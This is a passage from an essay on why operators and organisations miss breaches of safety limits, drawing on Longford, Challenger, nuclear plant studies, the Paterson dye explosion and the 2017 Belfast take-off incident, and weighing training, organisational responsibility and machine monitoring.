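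GP905 could become dangerous without any rise in pressure. Its steel turned brittle below about −27°C, so the stress it could safely bear fell as it cooled. The Commission found that even at −48°C, the internal pressure alone would not have broken the vessel. A temperature difference of around 20°C between parts of the vessel would have supplied the extra stress.

So the crew needed to know both that cold had made the steel brittle and that reheating it could break it. Someone who knew only that GP905 was far too cold might well have tried to warm it up.

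### Two hundred years of experience

The Commission found that neither the operators nor their supervisors knew the dangers of losing the oil flow. It called this ignorance "directly attributable to a deficiency in their initial and subsequent training". According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1999), the Commission named Esso's failure to give employees the right knowledge as the ultimate cause of the accident.

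The Victorian coroner's finding, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, contains strong evidence for training. A maintenance fitter named Vandersteen, who had learned about brittle steel in the Navy, saw the same ice as everyone else, recognised the danger and left the area just before the explosion. The judge who sentenced Esso for safety offences described him as the only man there who knew of the danger.

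Mike Shepard, a production coordinator who had worked at the plant since it opened, said he had realised that an impact could fracture the metal if it got too cold. He saw ice on GP905 some time after 12:16 and tried to reduce the flow of hot oil through it, but the control room operator misheard which controller he meant. Shepard then turned a switch beside the vessel, apparently unsure what it would do, and GP905 broke moments later. His general knowledge had led him towards a sensible action, but he had only minutes left and did not know well enough how the equipment would respond. Vandersteen's better understanding got him out of danger but did not stop the restart.

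The people gathered at GP922 had more than 200 years of combined experience at Longford. People learn from outcomes they have seen, and before the day of the accident a loss of oil flow had not broken a vessel. Four weeks earlier, on 28 August, the flow had stopped in much the same way. Less gas was coming in, the heaters stayed on and the vessels never reached −27°C, so nothing broke and nobody filed an incident report. Anyone who remembered the August stoppage had some reason to think that losing the oil flow was merely inconvenient.

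Operators also often ran the absorbers for hours with high-level alarms active, and one who did so the night before the accident saw no danger in it. More years of working this way would have made the crew more comfortable with the warning signs.

Managers lacked the knowledge too. Esso's operations manager said that before the accident he had no idea that losing the oil flow for any length of time was hazardous. Esso budgeted every year from 1995 to 1998 for a study that would probably have found the hazard, but never carried it out. This is why people who blame organisations for accidents also cite Longford.

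### An instruction without a reason

Supporters of procedures can also cite the accident. The Commission found that the plant had no current procedure for a loss of oil flow. An out-of-date manual known as the Red Book told operators to shut down the absorbers in that case, which would have cut off the cold liquid and prevented the accident. Operators could have followed that instruction without knowing anything about steel.

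But the Red Book gave no reason for the instruction. An engineer on the Commission's technical team later wrote that the instruction disappeared when Esso standardised its procedures. Nobody has established why the editors left it out, but someone who does not know what a shutdown instruction prevents could easily cut it because it looks like an expensive precaution. If the instruction had included the words "because the exchangers will become brittle", an editor would at least have known what to ask before deleting it.

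This suggests that the people who maintain a procedure need to know why each limit exists, whether or not operators do. Otherwise, they may remove the prompts that operators rely on when they next revise the procedure.

### How nuclear operators decide what to look at

Longford shows what can happen when operators lack an explanation, but it gives little evidence of how operators use one when they have it. *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns, 2000) examines this in working nuclear plants.

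Researchers had mostly studied emergencies. According to a Krasnow Institute abstract for a talk on the fieldwork, people commonly assume that normal operation is placid and that monitoring it is like a vigilance task, in which a person waits for a rare signal against a quiet background. For the fieldwork, researchers visited two Canadian plants, one with almost entirely analogue, hard-wired instruments and a newer one with slightly more computer technology. They observed operators during normal operation and interviewed them about what they were doing.

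At any time, some equipment was under test or repair, some instruments were unreliable, and some alarms needed no action. The operators could see changes easily enough, but they found it harder to decide which ones mattered, because a reading that is normal during a test may be a warning an hour later.

To judge a reading, an operator had to know what the plant was doing at the time, which is the condition in a context-dependent limit. The operators worked this out from logs, conversations at shift changes, tours of the panels and knowledge of the work in progress, rather than waiting for an instrument to show it.

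The operators also made their own reminders. An operator who wanted to watch one chart recorder might leave its door open so that it stood out from the others in the row. Others put notes on the panels, or moved an alarm setting close to the present value so that the alarm would sound if the reading drifted. These reminders prompted checks that the operators would otherwise have had to remember to make, in situations that no procedure described.

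Nobody can concentrate on every reading for a twelve-hour shift, however well trained, but an operator who understands the plant can predict which reading will matter later in the shift and arrange to be told about it. This is perhaps the best argument for teaching operators why the limit exists. At Longford, somebody who knew that GP905 depended on the hot oil could have started watching GP905's temperature as soon as the pumps stopped, half an hour or more before the steel became brittle.

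The researchers watched skilled people at work but did not count the breaches those people missed, so the study cannot show how often the reminders succeed. A moved alarm setting is also a hazard if the next shift does not know about it. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) continued the research by looking at how control room technology affects monitoring.

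### Crews whose procedures did not fit

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested whether understanding matters less in emergencies, when nuclear crews have detailed procedures and strict rules about following them. They gave crews simulated faults that the procedures only partly covered.

The researchers used training simulators at two American plants. Up to 11 crews at each plant, usually of four or five people, went through two emergencies during their regular retraining. The researchers told the crews to respond as they would in the real plant and filmed them. They then searched the recordings of 38 runs for useful actions that no procedure step had called for.

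One step, a small example of a context-dependent check, required crews to determine whether the pressure in every steam generator was "stable or increasing". Pressure can fall because a steam pipe has broken, but it also falls when the crew deliberately cools the plant. Crews were trained to treat the pressure as "stable or increasing" if their own cooling explained the drop, so the correct answer to a plainly worded question could be the opposite of what the gauge showed.

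In one of the emergencies, reactor water leaked into a low-pressure cooling system and burst a pipe in another building. The relevant procedure step was to identify and isolate the leak, with no advice on how. Eight of the 11 crews ended with an explanation for all the symptoms. Two believed they had two separate leaks, and one never got beyond a vague idea of the problem.

All five crews that noticed an early alarm from the cooling system went on to check that system's readings. Of the six that missed the alarm, five also missed the abnormal readings on the control board. The main sign of trouble there, a high pressure, disappeared once the pipe had burst. So even here, where the procedures left crews to work things out, crews mostly applied their understanding after something had prompted them to.

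The other emergency combined a loss of water to the steam generators with a leaking relief valve on top of the pressurizer, the fault that had misled the crew at Three Mile Island. At first the crew's own cooling could explain the falling pressure. Later the water level in the pressurizer rose while a steam bubble formed in the reactor vessel, which cooling could not explain. In the version where the water supply was never restored, five of eight crews identified the leak. One of the other three saw the same symptoms but attributed them to a different system being out of service.

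Those eight crews also had to decide whether to turn on the emergency water pumps by hand. The only written guidance was a caution that they might need to do so "if conditions degrade". Conditions had plainly degraded, but six crews said afterwards that they thought they had to wait until the plant met a specific criterion elsewhere in the procedures. Only one crew decided to start the pumps, and it delayed doing so. A supporter of procedures would say that the caution needed a number, while a supporter of training would answer that these crews had learned to look for permission when they should have been weighing the danger.

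Understanding was more useful for catching mistakes. In three of 20 runs, a crew missed an instruction to switch procedures and continued with the wrong one. Each crew noticed two steps later, when it reached a check on an automatic action that it knew had not occurred and was not needed, and went back and found the missed instruction. In another scenario, most crews recognised that some steps would undo what they had just done to restore cooling, and did not follow them.

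Roth and colleagues concluded that crews need to know the goals and logic of their procedures as well as the steps. They acknowledged that the results allowed other readings, since rewriting a page could close some of the gaps, and crews that followed every step by rote would eventually have reached instructions that prevented severe core damage. But the plant would have been in much worse condition by then. In one scenario, the water level in the reactor vessel would have had to fall below 40% on its gauge before crews reached those instructions.

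The study is good evidence that crews sometimes have to reason beyond the written procedures. It is weaker evidence that more training would help, because the researchers did not compare crews who had been taught the reasons with crews who had not. In their summary, they report that about 10% of crews had difficulty identifying the problem and acting on it. But three of 11 crews failed to give a full and correct explanation of the burst pipe, and three of eight failed to give one for the relief valve. With 11 crews, the observed success rate of 73% for the burst pipe is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%.

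### Does explaining the reason help?

Laboratory experiments can make the missing comparison, and their results are mixed. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1984), Kieras and Bovair taught people to work a small control panel from a fictional starship. One group learned the operating procedures by rote, while the other first learned how the device worked inside and then had the same procedure training. The second group learned the procedures faster, remembered them more accurately and was much more likely to find shortcuts for inefficient procedures.

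Morris and Rouse (1985) got a less encouraging result in *The Effects of Type of Knowledge upon Human Problem Solving in a Process Control Task*. Their participants ran a simulated plant and had to deal with familiar and unfamiliar faults. Each participant received procedures, the principles governing the plant's behaviour, both, or neither. A written test confirmed that the groups had learned different things. The people with procedures kept the plant more stable. Knowing the principles made no detectable difference, even with unfamiliar faults, where understanding is supposed to help.

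A further experiment by Kieras and Bovair may explain the conflict. They varied what they told people about the device and found that general principles helped little. Knowing which control was connected to which component did help, because people could work out the procedure from that.

If the same holds in a real plant, operators would benefit more from a few facts about their own equipment than from a lecture on the metallurgy of brittle fracture. At Longford, those facts would have been that GP905 got all its heat from the returning oil, that it could drop below −27°C within an hour of the oil stopping, and that hot oil must not go back in while the metal was that cold.

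People can also know something and not think of it in time. *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) discusses experiments in which people read a story containing the solution to a later puzzle. Only about 30% used it unprompted, compared with about 75% after a hint that the story might help. Most had the knowledge but did not connect it with the puzzle. The same may have happened at Pueblo, where the captain mentioned the ice but neither pilot corrected the landing speed for it.

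Reasons might also affect whether people obey a limit once they have noticed it. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. For a small favour, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") worked about as well as a real one. For a larger favour, 24% agreed when they heard no reason or an empty one, and 42% when they heard a real one. Letting a stranger use a photocopier is very different from shutting down a gas plant, but the result fits the idea that a real reason matters most when compliance demands a lot, as it would have for a Longford supervisor with a city waiting for gas.

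None of these experiments directly tested whether operators who know why a limit exists notice sooner when it has moved, and their participants were not experienced operators. The results support teaching specific facts about the equipment, but they provide little evidence that a good grasp of theory makes people vigilant.

### Knowledge that fades

The main practical objection to relying on understanding is that it is hard for a company to maintain, because people forget what they do not use, while a written checklist stays the same. Arthur and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined the results of many earlier experiments and found that performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. At that point, the average person does worse than about 92% of the group did at the end of training. Performance fell more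 on mental tasks than on physical ones. An operator who hears an explanation of brittle fracture once, and may never need it, will probably forget it.

Knowledge also varies from person to person. At Longford, whether someone understood the danger depended partly on whether they had been in the Navy. Managers could not have relied on that, or even learned of it from Esso's training records.

Variation within a crew has one advantage, because only one member needs to understand the problem and speak up. In the burst-pipe emergency, five crews began with an implausible explanation. Three of them later found a better one, and each time it came from someone other than the person who had suggested the first. But crew members who have all taken the same course are likely to share the same gaps in their knowledge.

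Refresher training like the sessions Roth and colleagues used is one remedy, and it can give crews practice at telling the effects of their own actions from those of a fault. But simulator time is expensive, and no programme can rehearse every limit often enough for crews to remember it well.

A simpler remedy is to write the reason into the step, as a good caution already states the hazard. A step for Gas Plant 1 might have read: "IF hot oil flow stops, THEN close the absorber outlets, because GP905 will become brittle below −27°C." Operators would see the reason when they needed it, so it would matter less whether they had attended the training or how long ago it was. But a page full of reasons would make the actions hard to find, so nuclear plants keep longer explanations in separate background documents, which instructors can teach from and crews can study before an emergency.

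Including reasons in procedure steps makes the choice between procedures and understanding much less important, but only for situations that somebody has foreseen. A reason in a step helps an operator who is reading that step. When the oil stopped flowing at Longford, the current manual had no step for it, and the crew had to rely on what they already knew.

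## The case that the organisation failed to set or communicate the limit

The Longford crew did not know about the danger to GP905, partly because Esso had never done the hazard study that would probably have found it. People who blame organisations for missed breaches start from cases like this. An operator can compare a reading with a limit only if someone has worked out the limit, written it down correctly and passed it on. Even a correct limit stops working as a warning once people have exceeded it many times without harm.

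If the organisation failed to set or communicate the limit, better checklists and training will not help by themselves, because the people who write them will also have the wrong number or none at all. The engineers and managers who set the limits have to fix the problem.

### A temperature that nobody had to report

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch from Florida on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, which had to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the boosters, compared using cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. How well the joint sealed therefore depended on its temperature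 at launch.

Early on the morning of the Challenger launch, an ice team inspected the launch pad with an infrared thermometer and measured about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the team did not report these readings because NASA had no launch limit for surface temperature. Charles Stevenson, who supervised the team, confirmed this in his testimony.

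The team was careful. According to NASA's own review, it went to the pad three times that night and morning and removed about 95% of the ice from the water troughs beneath the boosters, because flying ice could have damaged the shuttle. It also told managers about the ice, as its job required.

NASA did have other temperature limits. The air had to be at least 31°F, and it was. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, told the Presidential Commission that the boosters' recovery batteries and a fuel module also had low-temperature limits. The boosters' propellant had to average at least 40°F, and NASA estimated that it averaged 55°F. Allan McDonald of Thiokol thought it absurd to rely on that average. He said propellant insulates so well that a booster could stand for hours at 100 degrees below zero and the average would drop by only a few degrees. A crew would therefore have learned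 nothing about the seals by checking the propellant limit.

Jesse Moore, the official who gave final approval for the launch, was never told about the ice team's readings. The Los Angeles Times' *Official Was Never Told How Cold Booster Got* reports that he testified he would have asked more questions, including why the two boosters differed. He might still have approved the launch, since the thermometer was hard to calibrate and anyone he asked might have blamed the instrument. A member of the ice team later corrected the lowest reading to 19°F and estimated that the seal area had warmed to between 28 and 30°F by launch.

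### The argument about 53°F

The better-known failure happened the night before. Thiokol's engineers had seen the forecast, and in a telephone conference with NASA they recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F. That was the calculated temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, when more hot gas had got past a primary O-ring than on any other flight.

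NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly had no data to quantify the risk. Mulloy objected that there was no launch limit for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching.

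Moore and the launch director did not hear about this argument either. Mulloy explained that he had not reported it to his superiors because the launch would not violate any launch limit. So the missing limit made the argument harder to win and gave Mulloy a reason not to report it.

The ice team had a temperature reading but no limit to check it against. Thiokol had proposed a limit of 53°F about ten hours earlier, when its engineers had only a forecast. Even after correction, the reading was 34 degrees below that limit. The ice team did not report it, so the people who had argued about the limit never had the chance to compare the two.

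A written limit also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate outside it. If NASA had set a minimum of 53°F, anyone who wanted to launch at 30°F would have had to show that it was safe. Without one, Thiokol's head of engineering testified, his team found itself trying to prove that the booster would fail, and could not. The launch director told the Presidential Commission that he would not have launched if the launch criteria had included a 53°F limit. This is good evidence that a written limit would have mattered, although he said it after the accident.

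### A written limit that did not match the analysis

A written limit can also be wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 87-65* (1987) describes an example at Crystal River 3, a nuclear plant cooled with water from the Gulf of Mexico. The plant's licence conditions allowed seawater up to 105°F, but engineers had assumed a maximum of 85°F when they analysed whether the plant could remove enough heat after a loss-of-coolant accident. An inspection found that the water had gone above 85°F, so the crew had run the plant in conditions the analysis did not cover while keeping to the written limit.

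Heat flows out of a plant more slowly when the water receiving it is warmer, because the rate is roughly proportional to the temperature difference. In an invented example, if the hot side of a heat exchanger is at 185°F, a rise in sea temperature from 85°F to 105°F reduces the difference from 100 degrees to 80, so the same equipment removes 20% less heat. An operator at Crystal River who read a sea temperature of 95°F would have calculated that it was 10 degrees below the licence limit, when it was 10 degrees above the limit in the analysis. Checking more often would not have revealed the problem, because the operator had the wrong limit to compare with.

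American rules require plants to derive their licence limits from the safety analysis. The notice does not explain how the two numbers at Crystal River came to differ, but such a mismatch can easily arise. For example, an analyst may show that the plant is safe at an assumed sea temperature, and someone else may write a limit into the licence without mentioning the assumption. If either document later changes, the people who use the limit every day have no reason to look for a conflict.

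Engineers at Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1, assumed that the containment, the building around the reactor, would be at 110°F when they analysed how it would withstand an accident, and at 120°F when they estimated how long the equipment inside would last. The measured temperatures ranged from 103 to 165°F, with one spot at 183°F. Staff had seen temperatures like these since the plant started up in 1974, but the conflict with these assumptions was not discovered until August 1987.

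Engineers sometimes estimate that the life of such equipment halves with every 18°F above the assumed temperature. By that estimate, equipment rated for 40 years at 120°F would last about seven years at 165°F, and the plant had been running for 13 years.

When a plant exceeds an assumption in its safety analysis, the analysis no longer shows that the plant is safe, though it may still be. The company that ran the Arkansas plant sent the regulator a new analysis and a list of actions to justify keeping it running, and may well have been right. But it should have had to make that argument in 1974. The Perry plant reduces the risk of such a delay for its pressure curves by setting new ones for each period of neutron exposure, so someone has to review the reasoning at a known time.

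### Eight hot batches in Paterson

In a bulletin for plant workers, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015) describes an explosion on 8 April 1998 at Morton International's chemical plant in Paterson, New Jersey. The plant was making Yellow 96, a dye for tinting fuel, and the explosion injured nine people. Operators had struggled to control the temperature in eight of the previous 32 batches.

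According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident*, operators mixed two chemicals in a kettle and warmed them with steam until they began to react. The reaction produced heat, so the operators switched to cooling water. As a batch gets hotter, the heat from the reaction grows exponentially, but the heat removed by cooling grows only linearly. Beyond some point the cooling cannot keep up and the batch heats itself faster and faster, which chemists call a runaway reaction. At 195°C the dye starts to break down, releasing gas and still more heat.

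That point depends on how much of the batch has yet to react. A temperature of 134°C was therefore a bad sign in an early step, when the batch should have been between 90 and 110°C, but would have been normal later, since the process ended at 150 to 153°C.

| Batch | Date | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1991 | 134°C in a step meant to end at 110°C |
| 5 | November 1991 | 120°C when it should have held at 108 to 110°C |
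| 14 | July 1994 | Above 150°C, the top of the chart, for about 30 minutes |
| 15 | September 1994 | Above 150°C for about 30 minutes |
| 18 | September 1995 | Above 150°C for 75 minutes |
| 28 | April 1997 | Rose too fast; "cooling water of no use" |
| 30 | October 1997 | Above 150°C for about 30 minutes |
| 31 | March 1998 | Above 150°C for about 45 minutes; operators recalled 180 to 200°C |

The operators regained control every time, and management never investigated. The operators' instructions contained an upper limit of 160°C, but the stated reason was that a hotter batch would have a lower yield and quality. Supervisors told the Board they regarded high temperatures as a quality problem. Operators did not always record high temperatures. One said he had told his supervisor about them, but he could not find a supervisor who remembered this.

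In the late 1980s, Morton researchers in England learned that the dye could break down violently. They recommended more tests and emergency controls, and in 1989 they faxed their review to Paterson. But the plant's safety file for the process left out this work. In 1995, a team studying the hazards answered the question "What if runaway reaction occurs?" with "Not Applicable".

In 1996 the plant moved production from a 1,000-gallon kettle to a 2,000-gallon one and made each batch about 9% bigger. Together the changes left about 10% less cooling surface per gallon, which lowered the temperature at which a batch could run away. Morton's rules required a safety review of such a change, but nobody carried one out. Staff crossed out the old quantities on the instructions and wrote in the new ones.

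The Board reports temperature problems in 20% of the 25 batches made before the change and in half of the six made after it. These figures add up to 31 earlier batches, but the bulletin gives 32. The rise is weak evidence by itself, because if the eight bad batches had been distributed at random among the 31, three or more would have been made in the larger kettle about 16% of the time. But the loss of cooling surface gives a physical reason to expect more temperature problems.

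The operators also made mistakes on the night of the explosion. They probably left the steam on too long and turned on the cooling water too late. They also began heating the mixture when it was hotter than the 40 to 42°C specified in the instructions. Supporters of procedures can fairly call this a missed written limit, but the instructions gave no reason for the starting temperature, and several earlier batches had also started too warm. Five people stayed beside the kettle as it passed 160°C because nobody had taught them that it could explode.

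### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this pattern the normalization of deviance. People in an organisation depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes normal to them. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that NASA engineers worked out what had gone wrong with the O-rings and fixed it. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

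The standard can move a long way without anyone deciding to move it. Suppose a plant's managers will accept a temperature up to 5 degrees above the highest they have already accepted. After eight such decisions the plant may be running 40 degrees over its original limit, although nobody has approved an increase of more than 5 degrees at a time.

Some of this movement did not show up in the paperwork that reached senior NASA managers. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not send them the reports required for anomalies. In July 1985, after serious damage to a seal, the project placed a formal constraint on future launches. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

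The Presidential Commission criticised managers for waiving constraints and keeping problems to themselves. Vaughan had also expected to find rule-breaking, but she told Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules. NASA's review partly supports her, since it found that the final readiness review had followed established procedures and still failed to address critical problems with the boosters. The disagreement affects the remedy, because NASA needed to enforce its rules if managers had broken good ones, but to change them if following them had led to the accident.

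The ice team's silence is a different kind of failure. The team had no limit to compare with readings of 8°F on a booster. Nobody had grown used to such readings, because no shuttle had launched in such cold.

Normalization of deviance is much easier to recognise after an accident than before one. An investigator who knows that the O-rings failed will pick out every earlier sign of damage, but engineers in 1985 saw those signs among many other problems that never destroyed a shuttle. They also had reason to think the joints would hold, because Thiokol had found that O-rings still sealed with pieces cut out of them, and the rings had worked in two tests at 30°F. A member of the Commission pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held even on the day of the accident.

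Accepting a departure from a standard is sometimes reasonable, because engineers learn from experience that some limits are too strict. Investigators study the plants that exploded and rarely count the plants where the same deviations did no harm, so nobody can say how strongly repeated deviations predict an accident.

But people can ask before an accident how much their experience proves. A shuttle with a 12% chance of being lost on each flight would still complete 24 flights about 5% of the time, so 24 successes cannot rule out a risk of more than one in ten. Morton's eight recoveries were weaker evidence still, and could not rule out a 31% chance that the next hot batch would run away.

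Those figures also apply only if conditions stay the same, and in both cases conditions had changed. Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle, and Paterson had a bigger kettle. The tests on damaged O-rings took place at ordinary temperatures, and the two tests at 30°F did not use a real joint. So even without hindsight, a manager could have asked whether the reassuring evidence came from the conditions expected the next day.

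Operators can also stop following a clear limit with a compulsory response. The same AIChE bulletin describes a California refinery where operators were required to shut down a reactor if it went above 800°F. The reactor had exceeded that temperature several times, and they had kept it running. In January 1997 the temperature apparently passed 1,400°F and a pipe burst, killing one person and injuring 46.

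### Keeping limits tied to their reasons

People who hold this view want hazard study teams to ask when each limit stops being valid. The Board gives examples of questions the Paterson team should have considered, such as what would happen if one ingredient was warmer than specified when operators added the other. A team that works through such questions will often find that a limit depends on something nobody had written down, such as the size of the kettle.

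But a study depends on the information its members have. The Paterson team considered a runaway reaction but got the answer wrong because it had not seen the research from England. Sometimes only a laboratory test can reveal the hazard. In November 2024 a reactor exploded at a caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. Insurance Journal's *Runaway Reaction Likely Caused Fatal Explosion at Food Color Plant in Ky* (2025) reports that in later tests the ingredients could undergo a runaway reaction even within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure. So operators could have had an explosion even if they had kept every reading in range.

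The next recommendation is to keep the basis of each limit on record, along with the changes that should make someone review it. Using what investigators later found, the records for three of these limits might have read:

| Limit | Basis | Review when |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger: O-rings at 53°F or warmer | Coldest previous flight; temperature at which the seal fails unknown | Forecast is colder, or new cold tests are available |
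| Crystal River 3: seawater at 85°F or cooler | Value assumed in the analysis of cooling after an accident | Sea gets warmer, or the licence or analysis changes |
| Paterson: batch at 160°C or cooler | Dye breaks down from 195°C, and cooling may fail to keep up before then | Kettle, batch size or method of mixing changes |

People can also use a record like this to judge how much to trust a limit. The 53°F figure came from experience, and nobody had found the temperature at which the joint would fail. Mulloy was entitled to question it. But if the record had existed a year earlier, it would have shown NASA which test to fund. Boisjoly said that he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back.

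The record has to be where people will use it. Paterson had the English research in its files, where it helped nobody. The operators' instructions should give the reason for a limit, and whoever approves a bigger kettle should have to read that reason first.

Finally, staff need a way to report odd readings that break no rule. On the day before the launch, NASA asked everyone involved to report any constraints. An engineer can answer that honestly by checking that no listed limit has been exceeded. If managers had also asked what had surprised people, the ice team might have mentioned that one booster seemed 17 degrees colder than the other. The usual advice is to report deviations. AIChE tells workers to report when a process exceeds a critical limit, and the Board told Morton to investigate departures from normal limits. Both instructions would have helped in Paterson, but they would not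 have been enough for the ice team, which had no limit to compare its reading with.

Reporting every surprise means somebody must spend time reading the reports, even though most surprises are harmless. On launch morning, NASA would have needed someone who understood the boosters well enough to see why a reading of 8°F mattered, and who had the authority to delay the countdown while others checked the thermometer.

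The person reporting also has to say what should happen next. On the same morning, managers from Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA they could not assure it was safe to fly with so much ice on the pad. The president of Rockwell's Space Transportation Systems Division thought the company had advised against launching. NASA's managers took this as a reservation, and the Presidential Commission agreed that the advice was ambiguous. A request to hold the countdown until someone had explained the ice would have been much harder to misunderstand.

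## The case for having a machine make the comparison

Even when an organisation sets the right limit, explains it and writes it into the right step of the procedure, somebody still has to compare it with the reading. A machine can work out the current limit and check the margin several times a second without being prompted, and sound an alert when the margin gets too small.

Engineers who favour this approach say machines are more diligent than people, but they often also argue that human senses cannot detect some breaches in time, however good the training or the checklist. Their best example is probably a holiday flight that left Belfast in July 2017.

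### Belfast, 21 July 2017

Airliners rarely need all their thrust to take off, and pilots usually set less to spare the engines. Jet engines produce less thrust on very hot days, so one way is to enter an assumed temperature, higher than the real one, into the flight management computer, which then sets the thrust that would be available in that heat. The computer also needs the real outside temperature, because a fan can turn more slowly in cold air and still produce the same thrust.

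The flight was a Boeing 737-800 of the Canadian airline Sunwing, bound for Corfu. *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-86J, C-FWGH* (2018), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes how the error arose. Each pilot calculated the take-off performance separately on a tablet, and both got it right. The crew then entered the correct assumed temperature, 47°C, into the flight management computer, but entered the outside temperature as −47°C when it was actually 16°C. After a delay they recalculated, correctly again, and entered the new assumed temperature of 48°C, but this time they entered −52°C as the outside temperature.

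The fan speed needed for a given thrust varies roughly with the square root of the absolute temperature, which is 221 kelvin at −52°C and 289 kelvin at 16°C. The square root of 221/289 is about 0.87, so the computer would have set a fan speed about 13% too low. Thrust falls faster than fan speed, and the engines delivered 60% of their maximum rated thrust, although the crew had intended part of the reduction from the maximum.

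The crew did not recognise the slow acceleration until the aircraft was fast approaching the end of the runway. It left the ground at the very end, struck a 36 cm tall approach light 29 metres beyond the runway, and then climbed very slowly. The pilots applied full thrust only when they were about 4 km from the runway and 800 feet up.

Nobody was hurt, the aircraft was undamaged, and it flew on to Corfu. Controllers in Belfast tried to reach the crew through another control centre, but the airline eventually contacted them after they had landed. The flight was lucky that the ground beyond the runway was clear and did not rise. If an engine had failed at the critical moment, the aircraft could not have continued its take-off without more thrust from the other engine, and the crew would barely have had room to stop.

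### Why nothing stopped the take-off

The two tablet calculations gave the correct assumed temperature, but the tablets did not display the fan speed. The crew therefore had no independent figure to compare with the flight management computer's fan speed, which was the first number on the flight deck to show the effect of the mistake. If the pilots cross-checked the entries, they missed both the wrong outside temperature and the unusually low fan speed.

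The computer accepted −52°C, a normal temperature at an airliner's cruising height, for a summer afternoon at sea level. Its software did not compare the entry with the temperature the aircraft was sensing. A later version made this comparison, and the AAIB concluded that it would have alerted the crew. The update was already available, but it was optional, and Boeing's recommended deadline for installing it was still 18 months away.

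That left the take-off run itself. The acceleration an aircraft needs is a context-dependent limit, because it depends on the speed needed for lift-off and the length of runway available. If the acceleration is constant, the smallest that will do is

*a = v² / 2d*

where *v* is the lift-off speed and *d* the distance. Suppose that an aircraft lifts off at 75 metres per second, about 146 knots. It needs at least 1.41 m/s² on a 2,000-metre runway and 0.94 m/s² on a 3,000-metre one. An acceleration of 1.2 m/s² would therefore be enough on the long runway, but on the short one the aircraft would reach the end 344 metres too soon. Real take-offs need a further allowance for stopping or for losing an engine.

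The pilot feels the same push in the back on both runways. Pilots also feel a wide range of normal accelerations, because aircraft weight and thrust settings vary from day to day. The AAIB found that pilots are unlikely to recognise when acceleration is too low for a particular runway, and listed "normal limitations in human performance" among the contributory factors. This finding is unusual because it rules out telling crews to pay more attention as a remedy.

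A procedure could still help. Some military crews calculate the speed they should have reached by a particular point on the runway and compare it with their actual speed as they pass, so they don't have to judge acceleration. But someone has to calculate a new speed for every take-off, and a wrong entry could make that speed wrong too.

Even a pilot who notices the problem may not respond correctly. Autothrust moves the thrust levers during a normal take-off, so the pilots have less contact with the setting. They have learned to close the levers and stop if something goes wrong early in the run. At V1, the speed beyond which they should continue the take-off, they take their hands off the levers. They don't have to add thrust after an engine failure, because the planned setting on the remaining engine is supposed to be enough. Nothing in this routine leads a pilot to push the levers forward,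 which the Belfast crew needed to do once they were too fast to stop.

### What an acceleration monitor could prevent

Engineers had tried and failed to write specifications for take-off monitoring systems. The AAIB attributed the failure to a preference for more sophisticated, complex versions. It called for a simpler device that checks only the acceleration early in the run, while the crew can still stop comfortably. The investigators applied such a method to the Belfast take-off and found that it would have alerted the crew. They recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA sponsor a specification and that EASA then develop a certification standard.

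Airbus already had a system of this kind, which is now standard on the A350 and A380. It starts comparing actual with expected acceleration when the aircraft reaches 30 knots, and shows a red warning if the shortfall is more than 15% at 90 knots. Other Airbus functions check the pilots' entries for gross errors and check that the aircraft is on the intended runway with enough length ahead of it.

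EASA's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025) proposes making such functions compulsory. The agency reviewed 118 investigated occurrences from 1998 to 2023 in which crews used wrong take-off data or started from the wrong place. Seven involved a wrong outside temperature, as at Belfast. Its analysts then judged which functions could have prevented each one:

| Function | Occurrences it could have prevented, out of 118 |
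|---|---|
| Check the figures entered before take-off | 35 |
| Check the aircraft's position at the start of take-off | 61 |
| Monitor performance during the take-off run | 50 |
| At least one of these three | 105 |
| Only a system that weighs the aircraft and finds its balance | 8 |

The first two functions together cover 93 occurrences, and monitoring acceleration during the take-off run adds 12 more. Most of the benefit therefore comes from simple comparisons the aircraft can make before it picks up speed. The acceleration monitor is more valuable as a backstop, because it responds to the effect of an error, whichever figure was wrong.

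The figure of 105 is an upper estimate. It comes from judgements made after the event, about cases serious enough for someone to investigate. It also counts a timely alert as prevention, although the Colgan captain got one and still pulled the controls the wrong way.

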